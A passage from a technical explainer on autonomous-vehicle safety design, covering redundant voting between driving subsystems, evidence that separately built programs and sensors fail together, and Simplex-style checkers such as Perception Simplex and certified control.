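If the guardian approves the primary's trajectory, the car follows it. Otherwise the car follows the fallback's. The guardian only has to accept or reject one trajectory, not choose whether to go left or right.

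For a yes-or-no decision, this gives the same result as a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. If the camera and radar give the same answer, that answer has the majority. If they differ, the lidar's answer is used, and it must match one of the other two, which makes a majority.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that the design keeps the benefit of voting, with an error of the order of *ε*² if the failures are independent. The reasoning is short. Let *P*, *G* and *F* be the chances that the primary, guardian and fallback are wrong. The car follows a bad trajectory in three cases:

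| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The primary errs and the guardian approves | *PG* |
| The primary errs, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback errs | *P*(1 − *G*)*F* |
| The primary is right, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback errs | (1 − *P*)*GF* |

These add up to *PG* + *PF* + *GF* − 2*PGF*. If all three chances equal *p*, the total is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, the same as for the vote.

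The calculation uses one error rate for the guardian, but the guardian can either accept an unsafe trajectory or reject a sound one. If every error has a chance of one in 10,000, the design fails about three times in 100 million. If engineers make the guardian stricter and it rejects one sound trajectory in 100, the failure rate rises to about one in a million, because the car depends on the fallback much more often. The fallback can keep driving where a simpler backup would have to stop, so passengers might not notice the extra rejections. This is an advantage over emergency braking, but the fallback must drive about as well as the primary.

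The rule also leaves the fallback's trajectory unchecked. If both driving systems miss a pedestrian, the guardian may detect the danger and reject the primary, but the car will then follow the fallback's trajectory and still hit the pedestrian. Independence between the two driving systems therefore matters as much as a good guardian. They could fail together if, for example, both used the same faulty map, like the one that mislabelled the edge of the lane in Cruise's crash.

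Switching between drivers can itself cause failures. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of research on backup plans, warns that handover and voting logic adds complexity and potential failure modes, and that research on safety algorithms gives these too little attention. The 3*p*² formula has no term for such failures. If the switching software failed once in a million hours, that alone would exceed the target of one failure in a billion hours by a factor of 1,000.

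### On the road in 2026

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) says the company's approach is based on the 2024 safety architecture. Mobileye applies this approach to Chauffeur, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road, and to Drive, its driverless system. Volkswagen's ride-hailing company MOIA uses Mobileye's technology, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*.

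*Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026) reported that by July 2026 MOIA was offering free rides in Hamburg in electric ID. Buzz vans and planned to start in the United States later that year. The Hamburg vans still had safety operators on board, who may have prevented some crashes, so a good safety record there would be weak evidence that the guardian and fallback work. Carrying passengers with an operator on board also doesn't mean the vans are certified to drive without one.

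In January 2026, Shashua announced that Mobileye was adding a slower layer of software that would reason about the wider situation on the road (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*). The company keeps this layer separate from the fast decisions that safety depends on.

Mobileye also plans to run its own robotaxis in an American city in 2027, which would make it a competitor of the carmakers that buy its system (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). Herger (2026), in *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?*, raised the possibility that Volkswagen would replace Mobileye with Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end networks, but neither company had confirmed this.

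## Tests of whether separately built systems fail separately

Mobileye's vote is as reliable as calculated only if the three subsystems rarely fail together, and a developer can't find that out by testing each one alone. Researchers have tested this by building several versions of one system, giving them all the same inputs and counting the joint failures, though the best-known experiment didn't involve cars.

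### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the versions vote on each answer. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the answers against a thoroughly tested 28th version.

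The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures in a million. If *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ are the programs' separate chances of failing, *P*₀ the chance that none fails on a given input and *P*₁ the chance that exactly one does, then independence gives

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

chance that two or more fail together = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would lead us to expect more than one to fail on 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In fact, more than one failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

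Some pairs of programs failed on almost all the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the California programs failed on every one of those inputs. By chance, the two would probably have had no failures in common.

Several programmers made the same mistakes. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either mistake. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with other programs.

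### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the work a class project with a "casual programming process" and too little testing. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

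Knight and Leveson replied that the critics should have counted joint failures instead of identical faults, and had never tested for independence. Two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the six programs had practically the same design.

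Knight and Leveson had the better case on independence. A NASA-led team that included one of their critics tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The team also found that the programs did not fail independently. The complaint about student programmers is harder to dismiss, because the university experiments on both sides used students. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied.

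Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 69 combinations of coding agent, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with a predicted 115. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

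Programs written in different languages still often failed together. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

### Why hard inputs are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had explained in 1985 why separate development doesn't guarantee independence. Some inputs are harder than others, and systems tend to fail on the hard ones. Let *q* be the chance that a separately built system misses the pedestrian in a particular encounter. Two such systems both miss with probability *q*², and over all encounters

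average of *q*² = (average of *q*)² + variance of *q*

The squared average is what independence predicts. The variance is an extra that disappears only if every encounter is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, and each of two systems misses one pedestrian in ten in hard encounters and one in 10,000 in easy ones. Each system then misses about one pedestrian in 910 overall.

| Which encounters are hard | Both systems miss |
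|---|---|
| Prediction from independence | 1 in 830,000 |
| The same 1% for both | 1 in 10,000 |
| A different 1% for each | 1 in 4.8 million |

In the second row, the systems share no parts, and their misses are independent within the hard encounters. They still fail together 83 times as often as predicted, only because both have trouble detecting the same people.

The result in the last row is better than independent failures would give. This supports Mobileye's argument for using different types of sensor, provided that one sensor works well in the conditions that make the other fail. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, who extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory, likewise argued that deliberately using different development methods may make a multi-version system more reliable.

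### Shared errors in cameras, lidar and neural networks

Recent measurements confirm that neural networks trained on similar data share blind spots. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several camera-based detectors on 2,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. One detector was wrong about 19% of objects, counting both missed objects and false detections, and five different detectors were all wrong about the same 4.4%, or one in 23. If their errors had been independent, and each detector had been wrong about a fifth of the objects, all five would have been wrong about only one object in 3,000.

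Detectors with different designs shared fewer errors. Two versions of YOLO, a family of detectors, were both wrong on 14.5% of objects, while two detectors with dissimilar designs were both wrong on 7.1%. If their errors had been independent, each pair would have been wrong together on less than 4%. Systems can also share more than a design. Waymo, for example, builds its driver and its critic on the same underlying model.

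Using another company's model helps too, at least in a task unrelated to driving. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) measured how accurately general-purpose AI models picked out points on a computer screen. When a model chose a wrong point, a second run of the same model chose the same wrong point 64% to 83% of the time. A different model chose it 29% to 48% of the time. A voter would accept a wrong answer shared this way as correct.

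For cars, the more important comparison is between different sensors. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same real driving recordings, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. The table compares the share of objects that both detectors missed with the product of their separate miss rates.

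| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21% | 31.2% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29% | 37.1% |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

These rates are far higher than the rate at which a car would fail to detect someone in its path, because the test includes distant and mostly hidden objects and counts a detection in the wrong place as a miss. But the camera was clearly more likely to miss an object if lidar had missed it too. Within 10 m, the camera missed 33% of the objects that lidar had missed and 16% of those that lidar had detected.

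The measured overlap looks modest, at less than twice the prediction, partly because the miss rates are so high. Two sensors that each miss 19% of objects can miss together at most about five times as often as expected by chance, even if they miss exactly the same objects. Two systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and always at the same time, would fail together 100,000 times as often as expected by chance. A small excess of joint failures among common errors is therefore weak evidence about how often rare failures coincide.

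Cao and colleagues also had no data on how weather or lighting affected individual objects. Some shared causes of failure are unrelated to what the sensors can see. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software faults can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it.

### Retraining the driver can weaken its monitor

A safety monitor has to catch whatever mistakes the driving system makes, so its value can change when the driving system changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this in the CARLA driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. An end-to-end network, trained by trial and error, drove the car. A separate monitor used lidar and hand-written code to detect obstacles and brake.

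They saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination. Then they replayed the same drives with the monitor on, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes that it prevented, so

crash rate with monitor = crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage)

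The monitor itself stayed the same throughout. The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network.

| Traffic | Network | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

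In the heavier traffic, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second when the monitor was off, but 18% more when the monitor was on.

Further training had removed many of the mistakes that the monitor could have corrected. That alone would lower the coverage but couldn't make the car more dangerous, so the fifth version must also have made more of the mistakes that the monitor couldn't stop.

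A developer who measured the monitor's coverage once and reused the figure would have underestimated the crash rate. Averaged over all the traffic conditions, the second version's coverage implied 0.107 crashes per km for the fifth version, but the actual rate was 0.174.

The simulated cars drove very badly, with even the best crashing every few kilometres, and all five versions came from a single course of training. The monitor made every version safer, but the experiment did not count any crashes that needless braking might cause. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, and make no claim about how common it is. The result is still a good reason to test the driver and the monitor together after every retraining, although this costs far more than testing only the part that changed.

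### When 1% of failures are shared

Suppose that three subsystems each fail once in 100,000 hours and that the car follows the majority. By the 3*p*² formula from the previous section, the vote fails about three times in 10 billion hours if the failures are independent. Now let a fraction *β* of each subsystem's failures come from causes that defeat all three at once. The failure rate becomes roughly

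3(1 − *β*)²*p*² + *βp*

With *β* at 1%, the independent part is still about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the shared part is 10⁻⁷. The vote now fails about once in 10 million hours, over 300 times as often as it would with no shared failures.

| Share of failures in common | Hours between failures of the vote | Improvement over one subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 billion | 33,000 times |
| 0.01% | 770 million | 7,700 times |
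| 0.1% | 97 million | 970 times |
| 1% | 10 million | 100 times |
| 10% | 1 million | 10 times |

Making each subsystem more reliable doesn't solve the problem of shared failures. If each one fails a tenth as often and *β*, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, stays the same, the probability that both fail independently falls a hundredfold, but the probability that both fail from a shared cause falls only tenfold.

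To meet Mobileye's target of one failure in a billion hours, its separate systems could share no more than about one failure in 14,000, which is far too few to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that separately built versions of extremely reliable software fail independently, and that the subjective arguments for this assumption are too weak to justify it either.

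Redundancy still helps when subsystems share some failures. If 1% of failures are shared, voting is a hundred times more reliable than one subsystem. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one input in a million. Voting therefore made the programs roughly 18 times more reliable, rather than the more than 600 times expected from independent failures.

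The AI-written programs gained less. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence that the method is useful. But much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each.

A second system can also be useful because a difference between its output and the first system's can serve as a warning. Airbus ran two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs gave different results. A car could slow down when its two systems differ, though it would sometimes brake needlessly. The comparison would give no warning if both systems missed the same person.

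A tenfold or hundredfold gain is well worth having, but a developer should claim it only on evidence from the combined system. The money might also do more good elsewhere, but Knight and Leveson complained that almost none of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with spending the same resources on better testing or mathematical proof.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. A manufacturer may split a strict requirement between two elements if they are sufficiently independent, a method known in the standard as decomposition. For example, it can meet an ASIL D requirement with two elements developed to ASIL B, or with one ASIL D element and one that has no safety rating. Decomposition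 appeals to developers of learned planners, which are very hard to certify, because a certified supervisor could meet the strict requirement in the planner's place.

To show independence, the manufacturer has to analyse dependent failures. Engineers look for common-cause failures, such as those from a shared power supply, chip or piece of software, and for ways a fault in one element could spread to the other. They must then show that the design prevents or controls these failures. This is an engineering argument, and the standard does not require manufacturers to measure how often the elements fail together. Such an analysis can find a shared chip, but it would probably have missed the 180° mistake, which several people made separately.

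ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a camera that can't make out a person in dark clothing may be working exactly as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind. Two channels could therefore share no parts, have no faults, and still miss the same pedestrian.

The UN's new rules for automated driving systems rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities assess the argument, audit how the manufacturer manages safety and test the vehicle. The manufacturer must also keep reporting on how the system performs in use. So the manufacturer has to show that its backup is independent enough, and the authority has to decide whether the evidence is convincing. Joint tests like those of Terrosi and colleagues would be much better evidence of independence than a diagram that shows the two systems as separate.

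*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype supervisor that is only partly separate from the main driving software. It runs on its own processor, so a crash of the main computer would not stop it. It checks each trajectory in about 1.1 milliseconds and raises an alarm if the next one arrives late. But the prototype doesn't yet check for collisions, and even a finished version would miss any object the main software missed, because the design takes its list of surrounding objects from that software.

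## Simple checkers over complex drivers: Simplex and certified control

Voting works well only if the systems rarely fail together, which is hard to arrange and harder to demonstrate. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for control systems, avoids that requirement. It pairs a complicated system with one simple enough for engineers to prove correct. The complicated system can then fail in any way, as long as the simple one takes over in time.

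### A boundary and a switch

*Certified Control*, a 2020 proposal by Chow, Richmond and colleagues at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, describes Simplex as two controllers running side by side. The high-performance controller does the normal work and may contain neural networks. The high-assurance controller does less, and engineers build it with conservative methods.

The designers then define two sets of situations. The safe region excludes every unsafe outcome, such as a collision. The recovery region is a smaller set inside it, from which the high-assurance controller can always keep the system safe. That controller takes over when the system reaches the edge of the recovery region.

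Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry, and its simple controller can only brake. The car is in the safe region until it touches the lorry, but it is in the recovery region only while the gap is at least the stopping distance, which was 19.5 m at 30 mph in the earlier example. At 15 m the car is still in the safe region, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. If the switch checks the gap ten times a second, it also needs a margin of 1.3 m, the distance the car covers between checks.

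The proof of safety is short. The car starts in the recovery region, the switch acts before the car leaves, and the simple controller can always stop the car from inside that region. None of these steps depends on what the complicated controller does, so engineers don't have to understand it or show that it fails independently.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar scheme, according to Chow and colleagues. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

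The trusted base is the part of a system that its safety depends on. Engineers try to keep it small because proving it correct takes so much work. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, is about 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years to write by hand.

### Perception inside the trusted base

The switch in the lorry example relies on a measurement of the distance to the lorry. In a standard Simplex design, perception software outside the safety controller supplies that measurement. If the software misses the lorry, the switch operates as if the road were empty and leaves the main controller in charge, so even a flawless simple controller would not brake.

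Chow and colleagues' main objection is that Simplex assumes the controller is the most complicated part of the system, but in a self-driving car perception is more complicated and makes more mistakes. Since the switch relies on perception, perception is part of the trusted base, and engineers would have to prove it correct too. That would require an exact definition of which sensor readings amount to a pedestrian, and developers use machine learning because nobody can write one. Easier methods of proof would not solve this problem.

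One possible solution to this problem is to give the checker its own, simpler perception. Chow and colleagues first found this idea attractive but concluded that it would not work.

### Three demands on a checker

They argue that a checker has to meet three demands:

- It must be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- It must be honest, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action would be dangerous.
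- It must be sound, meaning that it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions. Softening a crash that it could have prevented is not enough.

A checker is sound if it misses no hazards and honest if it never intervenes needlessly. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a checker can be sound by never letting the car move, or honest by never intervening. To be both, it has to distinguish real hazards from harmless objects and sensor noise, which takes sophisticated perception that makes the checker too complex to verify.

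Automatic emergency braking can be fairly honest, but it isn't sound, because it may brake too late to prevent a collision. A checker that applies Mobileye's safe-distance rules to the car's full perception can be honest and sound, but nobody can verify the perception.

In falling snow, lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes, so an empty road produces many reflections close to the car. A simple checker might brake whenever more than 10% of the lidar points are too close. It would miss a motorcycle that accounts for only 5% of the points. Lowering the limit to 4% would catch the motorcycle, but the car would brake on an empty road if snow accounted for 8%. No single limit works when the snow produces more reflections than the motorcycle. Software that filters out the snow would help but make the checker harder to verify.

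These examples make a good case but don't prove that the three demands conflict everywhere. Much depends on what counts as a wide range of typical conditions. On a clear day at 20 mph, a simple detector might meet all three.

### Perception Simplex: detecting that something is there

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the checker its own perception and makes this workable by limiting what the checker has to do. Sha is a co-author, and the work comes from the University of Illinois group that argues for separating collision avoidance from the rest of driving.

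The detector doesn't identify objects, since the car can avoid hitting one by knowing only how far away it is and which line on the road not to cross. An object's height matters only if the car could drive under it. The design sets a strict limit on overestimates of distance because they can cause a crash, whereas underestimates may cause needless braking.

The detector uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, which involves no machine learning. A lidar sends out beams at different vertical angles. The algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the road, and works upwards, calculating the slope between each point and the next. The slope is near 0° on a flat road and near 90° on the back of a van. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

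Because this is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could calculate which obstacles the algorithm always detects. At distance *x*, the obstacle's height *y* must satisfy

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The minimum height rises with distance because the beams spread apart.

The checker compares the obstacles it detects with the driving system's list. If an obstacle is missing from the list and the car could hit it within the time needed to stop, the checker brakes. Otherwise, the driving system stays in control.

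The guarantee holds up to a maximum speed. If *D* is the distance available for stopping, *a* the braking and *L* the longest computing delay, then

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

In the simulations, the obstacle was 0.75 m high, like the back of a saloon car. With braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. At that speed the car would stop in about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m.

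A delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. In the researchers' timings, the detector and the braking logic together took up to 0.048 seconds, and brakes also need time to build up pressure. With a half-second delay, the limit falls to about 32 mph, which would still be fast enough for many city streets.

Bansal and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and from distances of 10 to 100 m. In some runs, they deleted the vehicle from the driving system's list of obstacles. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked fully and immediately. Above that speed, the car with the deleted obstacle crashed more often than the one that braked immediately. All 2,400 runs used this one scenario, so they check the calculation more than they test city driving.

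The researchers also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo. Of 7,565 labelled objects that the car might have hit, an automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and judged that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in the other ten the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes.

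If the 7,565 sightings were independent, finding no misses would show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one object in 2,500. But the same vehicles appear in frame after frame, so the number of separate encounters is much smaller. The recordings also didn't test for needless braking.

The guarantee has several gaps:

- It covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, which excludes a person walking into the car's path.
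- It requires fairly clear air. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range tenfold. A range of 10 m would reduce the speed limit to about 27 mph, even with the optimistic delay.
- It doesn't cover objects closer than the point where the lowest beam meets the road, 6.7 m away in the Waymo recordings. Other sensors have to cover that zone, where Cruise's robotaxi lost track of the woman it had hit.
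- The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that reduce false alarms.

The checker also stops braking once the driving system has detected the obstacle, even if the car will still hit it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. Hitting the deer may be safer than swerving into another vehicle. The checker can't determine which is safer, so it leaves the decision to the driving system.

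Because it looks only for missing objects, the checker would probably not have braked before the Tempe crash. Uber's software had detected Elaine Herzberg but mispredicted her path. Bansal and colleagues nonetheless list the crash among those in which perception failed to register an obstacle.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested another kind of error that a collision checker can't catch. They gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex-style safety layer reacted to collision risks but detected none of these faults. The car completed about 44% of its missions with or without the safety layer.

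### Certified control: making the driver supply the evidence

Chow and colleagues take perception out of the checker. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, so in their design the driving system has to find evidence that its next action is safe, and the checker only has to check that evidence.

The driving system sends the checker a certificate containing the proposed action and some sensor readings that support it. The certificate may also include an interpretation of the readings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so the driving system can choose which readings to submit but can't alter or invent them.

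For driving straight ahead, the readings are lidar points. When a pulse reflects from something 50 m away, nothing is blocking the line between the sensor and that point. The checker confirms that the points lie beyond the car's stopping distance, span the whole lane and leave no gap wider than a set limit. If they do, nothing wider than that limit is in the lane within the stopping distance.

This solves the snow problem. The driving system can use any method to discard reflections from snowflakes, and the checker works the same way regardless. If the driving system also discards the reflections from a fallen branch, the certificate has a gap where the branch is, and the checker rejects it. Perception Simplex lets the car continue unless the checker finds an obstacle, while certified control stops the car unless the driving system can show that the lane is clear.

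Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the checker accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. They then used thin plastic cables to represent branches and made the driving system mistake them for snow. The checker rejected the certificate, as intended. The checker had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 in the driving system's part, which used no machine learning.

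The width limit matters a great deal for pedestrians. The researchers' setting rules out obstacles at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, their stopping distance for 70 mph. They note that this would reveal a car but not a motorcycle. Since the gap between neighbouring points grows in proportion to distance, the same setting gives these limits at lower speeds, using the stopping distances for a half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s²:

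| Speed | Stopping distance | Widest obstacle that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 19.5 m | 18 cm |
| 45 mph | 39 m | 37 cm |
| 70 mph | 96 m | 90 cm |

A standing adult would leave a gap in the lidar evidence at 30 mph, but someone standing sideways might not at 45 mph. A stricter setting would need more points and take longer to check. The lidar also had only 16 rows of beams, so a thin horizontal object such as a car-park barrier, or a person lying in the road, could fall between two rows.

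A second certificate covered lane markings, which are harder to check because they are a convention rather than a physical obstacle. The checker tested whether the proposed lane lines were parallel and the right distance apart, and whether they matched bright lines or edges in a camera image. On recordings of real drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the checker caught several mistakes. It also rejected certificates when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production car.

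A bright reflection on a concrete barrier can resemble a lane line, so a third certificate added lidar points to show that the lines lay on the ground. With this certificate, the checker correctly rejected a strip of tape on a raised platform as a lane line. But it had to accept the driving system's estimate of where the ground was, so the trusted base again included some unverified perception.

These experiments didn't measure how often certified control would stop a real car needlessly. For example, a paper bag can leave the same hole as a rock. As tested, the lidar certificate would also prevent a car from following another at less than its full stopping distance, even though the car in front is moving too. Chow and colleagues suggest adding Mobileye's rules to the certificates, which could fix this.

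The design also assumes that engineers can explain why the driving system's actions are safe, but an end-to-end network provides no such explanation. A developer could write a separate program to collect lidar points along the network's chosen path, but the program would certify only that the path was clear.

| | Perception Simplex | Certified control |
|---|---|---|
| Where the checker gets its information | Its own lidar-based detector | Signed readings chosen by the driving system |
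| What the driving system must supply | Its list of objects | Evidence for each action |
| Driving system misses a person in the lane | Brakes if its own detector finds them | Rejects the action because the evidence has a hole |
| Driving system detects a person in the lane but keeps going | Does nothing | Rejects the action |
| Person about to step into the lane | No guarantee | Accepts the action until they do |

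Certified control protects better than Perception Simplex because it doesn't depend on why the driving system is heading for someone. Neither predicts what a pedestrian will do. In Tempe, certified control would have rejected the plan once Herzberg was in the car's lane, about 1.5 seconds before impact. That was too late to stop, but early enough to make the impact much slower. Perception Simplex is easier to add to an existing car and would probably cause fewer needless stops.

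In both designs, safety also depends on the sensors working correctly. If the lidar fails, the driving system and the checker may both lose the information they need.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

A checker that can only brake may leave the car stuck. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured this with a learned driver in the CARLA simulator. They recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle added, so the car drove as if it had detected nothing. They tested each system in ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in the next lane.

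| System | Collisions per run, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| With Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0% | 70% |

With the obstacle in the car's own lane, both safety layers prevented every collision, but no car finished its route, partly because the researchers ended each run when the car came to a full stop. The result for the next lane is more telling. No car hit the obstacle there, but Perception Simplex stopped the car in nine runs out of ten for an obstacle the car would have passed safely.

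Synergistic Simplex reduces this problem by letting the checker use the driving system's estimate of the lane. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignores the rest.

Designers normally don't let a checker rely on information from the system it is checking. Bansal and colleagues argue that a checker for obstacle detection can use the system's lane estimate if the lane estimate and obstacle detection don't feed into each other. A fault in obstacle detection alone then can't mislead the checker. For cases where both are wrong, let *f*₁ be the chance that the lane error alone causes a dangerous action, *f*₂ the chance that an unchecked obstacle error does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the checker.

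| System | Chance of a dangerous action when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ |
| With Perception Simplex | *f*₁ |
| With Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ |

The researchers call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on *f*₃. With *f*₁ at 20%, *f*₂ at 90% and *f*₃ at 50%, the chance is 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex. If a wrong lane estimate always misleads the checker, the checker gives no protection in this situation.

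Their definition of independence also requires only that neither function uses the other's output, which is too weak for safety. In the test car, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or a fault in a shared part of the network could make both wrong at once. The checker might then mistakenly place a person in the next lane and only release the accelerator. The researchers assumed that the lane estimates were correct, so their runs could not reveal this common-cause failure.

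In Synergistic Simplex, the checker can also send the planner the location of a missed obstacle before braking, so that the planner can propose a new path. The learned driver in CARLA couldn't accept this information, so the researchers tested the feature separately in another simulator, nuPlan. There the car completed 29 of 39 runs, in some cases by changing lanes before it had to brake.

*AutoAgent0* (2026), an October study from UCLA and three other American universities, does more to help the car keep going. A rule-based checker scores the learned driver's trajectories. If it rejects them all, a language model that can interpret images chooses from a list of 15 manoeuvres, such as reversing or going round an obstacle, and the checker scores that choice too. The researchers added the parts one at a time and measured the effect on 200 simulated routes with unusual hazards and ordinary counterparts.

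| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With the checker | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better detection for the checker | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With manoeuvres chosen by the language model | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The checker prevented most collisions, but the success rate fell slightly because the car often had no acceptable alternative to braking. The last addition got more cars to their destination but also nearly tripled the collisions. When the researchers gave the complete system the true positions of all objects, the success rate rose to 90.3%. That supports the argument from MIT that perception is the weak part.

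A stricter checker also left more cars stuck. In a smaller test on 34 routes, the chosen threshold led to two collisions, and two cars ran out of time. The strictest setting led to no collisions, but 12 cars ran out of time.

The simulator paused while the language model chose each manoeuvre, typically for about four seconds. A real car at 30 mph would travel more than 50 m in that time, so it would need another system to brake while it waited for the model.

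### A braking request that lost to the normal plan

A checker can detect a hazard in time and still fail if the arbitration rule favours the driving system. *AutoAgent0* describes one such failure, in a rival checker that the researchers built from Mobileye's safe-distance rules to compare with their own system. When animals crossed the road, the rival checker requested braking, but the car kept going because the normal plan had a higher score. The car eventually braked, but too late to prevent a collision.

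The researchers had given all the rival checkers the same arbitration rule. A checker's proposal replaced the normal plan only if it scored higher on

score = *S* × (5*T* + 5*P* + 2*K*)/12

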